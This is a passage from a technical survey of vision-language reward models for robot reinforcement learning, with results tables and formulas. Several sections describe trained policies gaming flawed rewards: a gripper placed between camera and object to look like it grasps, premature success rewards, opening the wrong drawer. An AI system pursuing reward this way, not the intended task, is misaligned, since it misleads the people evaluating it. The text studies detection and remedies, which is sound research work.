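*Robometer* also reports experiments on real robots, again with DSRL. With Robometer's rewards, a policy that picked up and placed objects in 20% of trials improved to 85% in at most 45 minutes of training. With RoboReward, it reached 55%, because RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot had picked up the wrong object. The program then ended the episode as a success and reinforced the mistake. RoboReward was at a disadvantage because it was trained to judge complete episodes, not to decide during an episode whether the robot was done.

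A dense reward can also reduce how far ahead the robot has to plan. Robometer tested each reward with discount factors of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, using fixed recordings of good and poor attempts. Its own reward worked best with 0.9, where a reward 20 steps away keeps only 12% of its value. Policies trained with Robometer's reward succeeded on average 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative.

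Robometer has two limitations that matter for tasks with several stages. It can't measure forces, so it can't distinguish a firm grip from a loose one until the object moves. It also receives only eight frames, however long the video. In a 150-second recording, evenly spaced frames are about 21 seconds apart, so a five-second visit to a scale would probably fall between two of them, and Robometer couldn't determine whether the robot had weighed the brick.

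### Progress relative to what remains

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, train a model to compare two moments instead of scoring one. It receives images from several cameras at both moments, as well as pictures of the start and the goal, and estimates how much of the remaining distance the robot has covered. If it has lost ground, the model estimates how much of its earlier progress is gone. With $\Phi$ as the progress at each moment, the target is

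$$H = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\Phi_{\text{after}} - \Phi_{\text{before}}}{1 - \Phi_{\text{before}}} & \text{if the robot advanced} \\[8pt] \dfrac{\Phi_{\text{after}} - \Phi_{\text{before}}}{\Phi_{\text{before}}} & \text{if it fell back} \end{cases}$$

If a robot's progress rises from 60% to 80%, it has completed half of what remained, so $H$ is 0.5. If its progress falls from 60% to 45%, it has lost a quarter of that progress, so $H$ is −0.25. A program can combine many such estimates and the result will stay between 0 and 1. Even a wrong estimate of 0.9 would raise the calculated progress only from 60% to 96%.

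Small errors can still accumulate over a long episode. Tan and colleagues therefore average three estimates: one that adds up the changes from moment to moment, one that compares the current images with the start, and one that compares them with the goal. An optional version gives little weight to a new estimate if the comparisons with the start and the goal disagree, which tends to happen in unfamiliar situations. This may catch some misleading images, but not one that causes the same error in both comparisons.

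The training data consist of 35 million pairs of moments from about 3,400 hours of video, covering more than 350 tasks. People marked where each stage begins and ends, and each stage counts equally, as in Grana.

Tan and colleagues fine-tune the model on one demonstration of each new task. They use its estimates in a form of reward shaping designed to leave the best policy unchanged. They report that one policy's success rate rose from almost zero to 95% after about 150 attempts, or an hour on a real robot. *Robometer* reports a ranking score of 0.45 for the model on Robometer's own test, but the model was tested without the goal image it normally receives.

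### Three questions, three models

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, trained a separate copy of Qwen3-VL for each of three questions:

- How complete is the task, in steps of 10%?
- Is the task complete, yes or no?
- Which of two frames is closer to the goal?

The progress model was fine-tuned on 11 evenly spaced frames from each recording in 24 collections, with elapsed time as the label. This reduced its average error from 0.38 to 0.30. That is still high, since a program that always answers 0.5 has an average error of 0.27 if the test frames are spread evenly over the recordings, like the training frames. But such a program would be useless as a reward because, unlike the progress model, it can't distinguish one frame from another. Average error is therefore a poor measure of how useful the progress model is.

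Wu and colleagues used the models to improve a policy on simulated tasks that were not in the training data:

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 53.4% |
| Robometer | 57.4% |
| Their "complete, yes or no" model | 57.0% |
| Their "which frame is closer" model | 56.6% |
| Their progress model | 58.9% |
| All three of their models added together | 55.3% |
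| The simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

Adding the three outputs together removed the benefit, probably because they have different scales and nobody had weighted them to compensate. The differences are small, and even the simulator's reward improved the policy by only 5 points. Each row comes from a single training run, so the table doesn't show how much the results would vary between runs. But Robometer, RoboReward and TOPReward finished in the same order as in Robometer's own ranking test, which gives that test some independent support.

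The program queries the progress model every 10 time steps and reuses its last output in between. It rewards the level of progress rather than changes in it, so the robot can accumulate reward by waiting, as with the held brick.

On real robots, Wu and colleagues used the progress scores to choose which of 60 recorded attempts a policy should imitate. They copied the best ones several times, cut others off shortly after their highest score, and discarded the rest. Each result comes from 60 trials:

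| Task | Starting policy | Scores from the original Qwen3-VL | Scores from the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open a drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

The 12-point gain on stacking could be due to chance, but the fine-tuned model improved the policy on all four tasks. The original model made the policy worse on two of them, with a large drop on the drawer task. Imitating badly chosen attempts can therefore make a policy worse.

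### Using one model for several stages

A general reward model can score a multi-step task one stage at a time. *Robometer* tests this on a real robot with a two-stage task. A vision-language model splits the instruction into two, and Robometer's success output determines when to switch from the first to the second, so nobody has to label the stages. The success rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward, partly because the program often switched at the wrong time.

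VLLR, a system by Yong and colleagues, uses two models. A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, receives the instruction and a description of the rooms and objects, and lists the stages of the task in order. A vision-language model, Amazon's Nova Pro, then uses this list and the last two camera images to identify the robot's current stage and estimate its progress on the whole task.

Querying Nova Pro at every training step would be too slow and expensive, so VLLR uses it only for the first 200,000 of 20 to 50 million steps. During these steps, VLLR trains only the critic. The policy then learns from a reward for completing the task and a small reward for confidence, which is higher when the policy strongly prefers a few actions to the rest.

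The confidence reward doesn't depend on whether the policy is right. If a policy with 20 possible actions gives one of them a probability of 90% and splits the rest equally among the others, it earns about 0.2 per time step. Completing the task earns 10, so 50 such steps earn about as much, before discounting. Yong and colleagues found that giving confidence too much weight made training collapse.

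They tested VLLR on simulated household tasks. FLaRe, the earlier method in the table, fine-tunes the same kind of policy with only a sparse reward:

| Task | Pretrained policy | FLaRe | VLLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 55.0% | 85.0% | 87.6% |
| Find an object and pick it up | 14.0% | 65.2% | 70.7% |
| Pick up a visible object | 90.1% | 91.8% | 97.0% |
| Visit every room | 40.5% | 60.9% | 68.3% |
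| Find an object by its use (new task) | – | 79.7% | 90.1% |
| Find an object by comparison, such as the largest apple (new task) | – | 66.3% | 67.4% |

The paper's summary reports a gain of up to 56 points over the pretrained policy, which matches the second row. FLaRe achieves 51 of these points without any dense reward. The summary also reports a gain of up to 5 points over earlier fine-tuning on familiar tasks, but the table shows 7.4 for visiting every room.

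The images contributed even less. On the task of finding an object and picking it up, robots trained with the sparse reward alone succeeded 65.2% of the time. Adding the progress estimates raised this to 68.0%, adding the confidence reward instead raised it to 69.2%, and adding both raised it to 70.7%. The progress estimates had a clearer effect on efficiency, since robots trained with them generally took shorter routes.

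### How one false reading removes the reward

VLLR pays the robot only when its estimated progress exceeds the highest value so far in the episode:

$$r_t = \max(\hat p_{t-1},\, p_t) - \hat p_{t-1}$$

Here $p_t$ is the new estimate and $\hat p_{t-1}$ is the previous running maximum. As in SUN, the robot gains nothing by waiting or repeating a stage. But SUN measures progress from exact positions, and when the estimates come from images, a single mistake can spoil the rest of the episode.

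Suppose that a robot has to find a laptop and pick it up, and that Nova Pro briefly mistakes a book for the laptop. Yong and colleagues give the readings 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 as an example. If the robot then goes on to complete the task, the rewards could be:

| Estimated progress | Reward with a running maximum | Reward for changes in progress | Running maximum after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
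| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 (false) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With the running maximum, the robot earns 0.8 for looking at a book. It then earns nothing for finding the real laptop and reaching for it, because its true progress has to pass 0.9 before it earns more. If it gives up after the fifth reading, it still keeps a total of 0.9, almost as much as it would earn for finishing the task. A reward for changes in progress takes back most of the mistaken reward one step later.

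The last column shows Yong and colleagues' solution. After each episode, a program compares every reading with the median of its neighbors. If the reading is higher by more than 1 divided by the number of stages, the program sets it to 0. With two stages, the limit is 0.5. The median of the two readings on either side of the false one is 0.15, so the false reading of 0.9 is over the limit. The program would not change a false reading of 0.6, because it is only 0.45 above the median.

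The filter relies on mistakes being brief. That is reasonable when a moving robot glimpses a book, but not when the robot stops in front of it. The camera image then stays the same, and the model will probably repeat its mistake. Once the false reading fills most of the window, it becomes the median, and the filter no longer removes it. A red brick left behind a blue one would cause this kind of lasting error.

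## How policies exploit generated rewards

A red brick standing behind a blue one can cause a reward model to give false rewards for the rest of an episode. This error may barely affect the results of a test on recorded videos, because few recordings contain that view. But in training it can outweigh everything the model gets right, because training shifts the policy toward whatever brings more reward, whether or not that reward is correct. When a policy earns a high reward without doing the intended task, researchers call it reward exploitation or reward hacking.

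### A reward model that is 99% accurate

Suppose a reward model outputs 1 for every camera frame in which the red brick seems to be on the blue one, and 0 otherwise. In a test on 10,000 recorded frames, 1,000 of which show a finished stack, the model is right 99% of the time. In all 100 errors, the gripper happens to hold the red brick between the camera and the blue brick, so that the red brick seems to rest on top.

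An arm can produce this view in 20 time steps and then hold still, while a real stack takes it 100 steps. In an episode of 150 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, the two returns are

$$\sum_{t=20}^{149} 0.99^t \approx 59.6 \qquad\qquad \sum_{t=100}^{149} 0.99^t \approx 14.5$$

An arm would earn four times as much reward by holding the brick in front of the camera as by stacking it perfectly. Once the policy does this, the same model misclassifies 130 of every 150 frames, and its accuracy falls from 99% to 13% because the frames are different. If the recordings had not included this view, the test would have shown no errors.

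Mu and colleagues make the same point about rewards trained only on a fixed set of recordings.

The direction of the error also matters. If the 100 errors had been finished stacks that the model marked as unfinished, the arm would have lost some reward, but training would not have steered it toward those frames.

### The gripper in front of the camera

A person can also make this mistake. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method, developed with DeepMind, in which a person watches two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the one closer to the goal. A program fits a reward function to these choices and uses it to train the policy. As the policy changes, the program requests more comparisons, choosing the pairs whose ranking is least certain. Christiano, Leike and colleagues report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that the method needs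 feedback on less than 1% of the robot's interactions with its environment. Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

A robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The people judging the clips couldn't tell from the flat image how far apart the gripper and the object were. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. More comparisons from the same view would probably not have helped, because people would have kept making the same mistake.

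### Rewards that come too early

In tasks with several stages, a common error is to count an early stage as success. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, used the vision-language model Qwen3-VL to judge from a video of each episode whether the robot had completed the task. In two tasks, placing a can and assembling a nut, the model often classified the episode as a success while the robot was still picking up the object. When they trained policies on the nut task with these rewards, the predicted reward rose but true success stayed at zero.

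In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern with larger models. They used GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro to estimate progress for robots that started with a random policy, and the policies soon learned behavior that raised the estimates without completing the task. Their own reward model, SOLE-R1, led to success on 24 of 40 tasks, while the general-purpose models led to success on fewer than 10. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra may do better. GPT-6 Astra was good at recognizing stages in Cao and colleagues' tests, but those tests didn't involve training a policy against its estimates.

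Computing rewards from a simulator's exact positions avoids errors from misread images, but policies can still exploit those rewards. Popov and colleagues' arm flipped its brick because the reward code measured the wrong point. Code written by a language model can contain similar flaws. For example, GPT-4o's reward machine gives a net reward for repeated grasping and dropping, although nobody has reported an arm that exploited this.

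### False rewards and missed successes

A reward model can err by rewarding a failure or by missing a success. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, compared these errors on a robot arm that had to reach a target point. A program randomly turned some negative rewards positive in one version of the experiment and some positive rewards negative in the other. The arm learned the task even when a very large share of its successes went unrewarded, but its performance fell sharply as false rewards became more common. Lin and colleagues explain that a false reward encourages the arm to return to the wrong place, while a missed success does little harm as long as the arm is rewarded for other successes.

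Equal rates of false and missed rewards can produce very different numbers of errors. If the arm spends 50 of 1,000 time steps at the target, a false-reward rate of 10% adds 95 false rewards, while a miss rate of 10% removes only five of the 50 true ones. The errors in the experiment were also random, so every wrong place had the same average reward and the target was still the best place to be. The experiment therefore measured how noise disrupts learning. A model that wrongly rewards the same view every time is more dangerous, because the policy can learn to stay where it gets that view.

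*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) came closer to this case by tying the false rewards to particular places, though in video games and grid worlds rather than with robot arms. One reward function left out a share of the true rewards for completing stages. The other kept them all but added a one-time reward of 0.1 at the same share of locations on the map. False rewards lowered the final score more than missing ones did, but there were again many more of them, since a map has many more locations than stages.

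Their explanation uses the return the agent can still expect. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 20 steps away is worth 0.82. If the agent did a stage wrongly and has to repeat it, the reward may be 100 steps away, which makes its true value 0.37. Huang and colleagues prove that overestimating the return like this weakens the guarantee on how close the trained policy comes to the best one, and that underestimating it does not.

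Researchers also found that image-text similarity is a poor measure of order. They joined two recordings and their two instructions, then reversed the order within one pair or cut part of it off. The similarity stayed high in both cases. Agents trained with such rewards scored lower in all three environments than agents trained with only the sparse reward. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the character earned rewards for falling off cliffs.

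Their remedy pays once per instruction, and only if the similarity passes a high threshold. It also subtracts the share of time steps $f$ on which the model recently considered the instruction fulfilled:

$$r = \max(1 - f,\; 0)$$

If the model detects "climb the ladder" in 90% of time steps, the reward for that instruction is only 0.1. Reducing rewards for frequently detected instructions in this way raised scores by an average of 67% for one reward model and 22% for another, but lowered them in one of the three games. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks, which have very sparse rewards, may exaggerate the harm of false rewards, and that rewarding partly correct behavior can help exploration.

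Later results from robot arms agree. Gumbsch and colleagues had a second model rewrite the task instruction up to 100 times, keeping each change that improved this score on a few demonstrations:

$$\text{share of failures recognized} + 0.01 \times \text{share of successes recognized}$$

For the can task, the errors on clips from three demonstrations changed as follows:

| Instruction | Unfinished clips that earned a reward | Finished clips that earned none |
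|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.1% | 0% |
| Rewritten | 0% | 31.2% |

Policies trained with the rewritten instruction succeeded much more often, even though the model now failed to detect almost a third of the successes. These policies put a lid on a pot with a real robot arm about as well as policies trained with a hand-written success test.

This trade has a limit. An instruction under which the model never reports success scores 1.00, and the rewritten instruction scores only 1.007. An instruction that recognizes every success but rewards 1% of failures also scores 1.00. To avoid a reward that is always zero, Gumbsch and colleagues repeat the search several times with different models and keep the best result.

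### The wrong drawer

Exploitation is harder to notice when the policy also gets better at the real task. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. They compared rewards from Robometer and RoboReward with the simulator's own measure of task completion:

| Reward | Change in success rate | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
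|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Simulator's measure | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Judged by success rate alone, all three would have looked satisfactory. The pattern was similar on a real arm. The arm opened the wrong drawer instead of the right one in 8.3% of trials before this training, 24.2% after training with Robometer, and 10.0% after training with the simulator's measure, with 120 trials in each case.

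The reason lies in how the reward compares outcomes. Training often includes a penalty for moving too far from the initial policy $\pi_0$. The ideal result of such training multiplies the probability of each rollout $\tau$ by a factor that depends on its reward:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{\,r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The table applies the formula to the drawer task, treating all rollouts with the same outcome as if they had the same reward. It uses $\beta = 0.5$, chosen to give changes of about the right size:

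| Outcome | Mean reward from Robometer | Share before training | Share according to the formula | Measured share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 0.64 | 17% | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.61 | 14% | 23% | 25% |
| Other failures | 0.18 | 69% | 47% | 48% |

Opening the wrong drawer earns slightly less reward than opening the right one, but far more than the average rollout, which earns 0.32. Training therefore makes both outcomes more common and the other failures, in which the arm achieves little, less common. When training pressure is weak, an outcome only has to score above the average of the rollouts it can replace to become more common.

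The usual accuracy test misses this because most failures are easy to recognize. If one success and one failure are picked at random, Robometer scores the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure is a wrong drawer, the figure is 54%, barely better than guessing. But wrong drawers make up only 17% of failures, so they hardly affect the average:

$$0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85$$

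Luo and colleagues also changed the instruction to name the upper drawer. Robometer still gave higher scores to rollouts in which the arm opened the middle drawer, so its scores reflected the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction named.

### Training on synthetic failures

One remedy is to include more failures in the reward model's training data. Videos played backward or paired with another instruction don't show an object slipping or colliding. *DenseReward* generates such events in a simulator. For each episode, a program places an object and a container at random on a table, selects a grasp from up to 50 candidates, and plans the arm's movements. It then disturbs the plan in a particular way:

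| Outcome | What the program changes | Reward label | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Nothing | Rises steadily | 2,303 |
| Collision | Turns off collision avoidance | Falls after the impact | 2,511 |
| Missed grasp | Shifts the grasp position | Falls after the attempt | 2,603 |
| Dropped object | Adds random rotations while carrying | Falls after the drop | 2,295 |
| Jittery motion | Adds small errors to the joints | Rises, but less | 2,514 |
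| Recovery | Causes a collision, then makes a new plan | Falls, then rises again | 255 |

A disturbance doesn't always cause the intended failure. A shifted gripper may still catch the object, for example, so the program checks the object's position and discards episodes that would have the wrong label. Recordings from three existing collections bring the total to 26,579 episodes. The reward model, based on the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, receives the current image and two earlier ones. It outputs a progress estimate and, if something has just gone wrong, a word such as "miss" or "fall".

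Including failures reduced DenseReward's average error from 0.131 to 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1. RoboReward's larger model had an error of 0.230 and Robometer 0.366, but neither had learned the labeling rules that the test used. On recordings of real robots from the DROID collection, DenseReward's error was 0.259, so its accuracy in simulation doesn't fully carry over to real robots.

The evidence from policies is more limited. When a controller chose each movement by DenseReward's score, the gripper's closest approach to the object averaged 23 centimeters, compared with 27 for the best alternative. On a real arm, adding DenseReward to an existing training method raised successes from six to eight in ten trials of stacking cups, and from four to seven in ten trials of putting a ball in a basket. Differences of that size can easily arise by chance. No policy was trained with the version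 of DenseReward that had no failures in its training data, so it is unknown whether the synthetic failures improve policies as well as predictions.

Both training experiments also kept a true success signal, which limits how much a policy can gain from the model's errors. In simulation, perfect scores throughout an episode add up to about 1, the same as the reward for completing the task. Ignoring discounting, a policy that received false perfect scores at every step would therefore earn no more than one that succeeded. On the real arm, each step before success carried a penalty of 1 minus the progress estimate, so a false score of 1 removed the penalty for waiting but added no reward.

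The choice of failures also matters. None of the six outcomes involves handling the wrong object, which is the failure that Robometer and RoboReward encouraged. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the scene. Schroeder and colleagues use a less specific method. They insert random movements into simulated demonstrations and sometimes guide the robot back to the expert's path. This produces varied failures, but random movements will rarely result in the robot cleanly opening the wrong drawer.

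### Updating the reward during training

Developers can't list every failure in advance, but a policy that exploits an error produces many examples of it. In the brick example, the misleading view makes up 1% of the recordings but 87% of the new policy's frames. Correctly labeling a small sample of those frames would therefore reveal the problem, and training on them could correct the model.

DrS works this way while it learns a reward, so a state that looks promising but never leads to success gradually loses its reward. The correct labels come from the simulator's stage indicators. Without a simulator, people have to supply them, and a single training run in the drawer experiment produced 5,040 episodes. Labeling only a sample takes less work but is less likely to detect a change. In 100 episodes from before training and 100 from after, a reviewer would expect to find about 14 and 25 wrong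 drawers, respectively, a difference that is borderline statistically significant.

### Human review and independent success tests

People who review videos can notice failures that nobody thought to measure, as when a student audience judged the gaits of Eureka's humanoid. The gripper case shows that reviewers need a view that includes the failure, such as one from a second camera. They also have to look for more than success, because a reviewer who noted only whether the middle drawer was open in the drawer task would have seen the policy improve.

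An independent success test has the same limitation. It would immediately have exposed the policies trained on GPT-5's estimates or on Qwen3-VL's early rewards, because their true success rates were so low. To detect a policy that opens the wrong drawer, the test has to count different kinds of failure separately. Even then, it misses episodes in which the arm opens both drawers, since these count as successes. The share of all episodes in which the arm pulled the upper drawer further open rose by 15.7 points under Robometer's rewards, compared with 5.0 points under the simulator's measure.

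The test also has to be independent in origin, unlike in ROSETTA, where the same language model wrote both the reward and the test.

### Checks before training

Testing a reward by training a policy takes a lot of resources. The simplest alternative is to measure the error of the reward's progress estimates, but a lower error doesn't reliably mean a better policy. RoboReward had a lower error than Robometer in the *DenseReward* test, yet policies trained with Robometer performed better both in its developers' experiments and in those of Wu and colleagues. Grana had lower errors than its competitors and produced better policies, but each result came from only 12 trials. As Luo and colleagues note, Fluri and colleagues showed in 2025 that a low training error doesn't guarantee low regret, the gap between the trained policy's true return and the best possible return.

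There is some evidence for judging rewards by their agreement with human rankings. In a study by Muslimani and colleagues, a score based on such rankings helped people pick the better of two rewards, but the test used only a small grid. Averaging over all rollouts can also hide a particular failure, as it did with the drawers.

Kim and colleagues trained REDS using a distance between rewards called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). EPIC removes potential-based shaping from both rewards, then correlates them over a chosen set of transitions, and the result depends heavily on that choice. In a simplified version that skips the removal of shaping, the reward model that is 99% accurate has a distance of 0.16 from the true reward on the 10,000 recorded frames. Adding 10,000 frames from the policy that exploits the model raises the distance to 0.62, close to the 0.71 between two unrelated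 rewards. A small distance on recordings therefore doesn't rule out exploitation in states they don't contain. The good results of REDS are only indirect evidence for EPIC, because the training had two other parts.

The check by Luo and colleagues uses the policy that the reward is going to train:

1. Run the initial policy between about 100 and 500 times.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, using the simulator or a person watching the videos.
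3. Score all the rollouts with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the rollouts they could replace.

The last step requires some knowledge of the policy. On the drawer task, opening a wrong drawer can replace any other outcome, so its reward is compared with that of all rollouts. In a second task, the arm had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so wrong stacks mainly replaced right ones, and the comparison is between those two outcomes. In one arrangement, Robometer gave wrong stacks an average reward of 0.67 and right ones 0.55. The check predicted more wrong stacks, and training raised them from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, it predicted no increase, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero.

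The prediction was correct in all nine studies, and Luo and colleagues made it before training in seven of them. In a set of smaller drawer experiments, the change in wrong-drawer failures had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap between the average score of wrong-drawer rollouts and the average score of all rollouts. Its correlation with how reliably Robometer ranked right drawers above wrong ones was only 0.10.

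The check can't detect a failure that the initial policy never produces. Someone also has to decide which failures to label, and the gripper hiding an object from the camera wouldn't have been a category if no one had seen it happen.

When the check rejects a reward, weaker training only slows the problem down. Luo and colleagues also tried giving no reward whenever the arm moved an object that the instruction didn't name, but on the drawer task successful attempts often nudged the other drawers and lost their reward too. Their solution is a program that, after each episode in the simulator, puts all unnamed objects back where they started, renders the images again and has Robometer score those instead. When a policy opens the wrong drawer, the new images show that drawer closed or nearly closed, and the average score for these episodes drops from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average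 of 0.27. Policies trained this way opened the right drawer about as often as those trained with the simulator's own measure. On the real arm, they opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, less than half as often as policies trained with Robometer's original scores.
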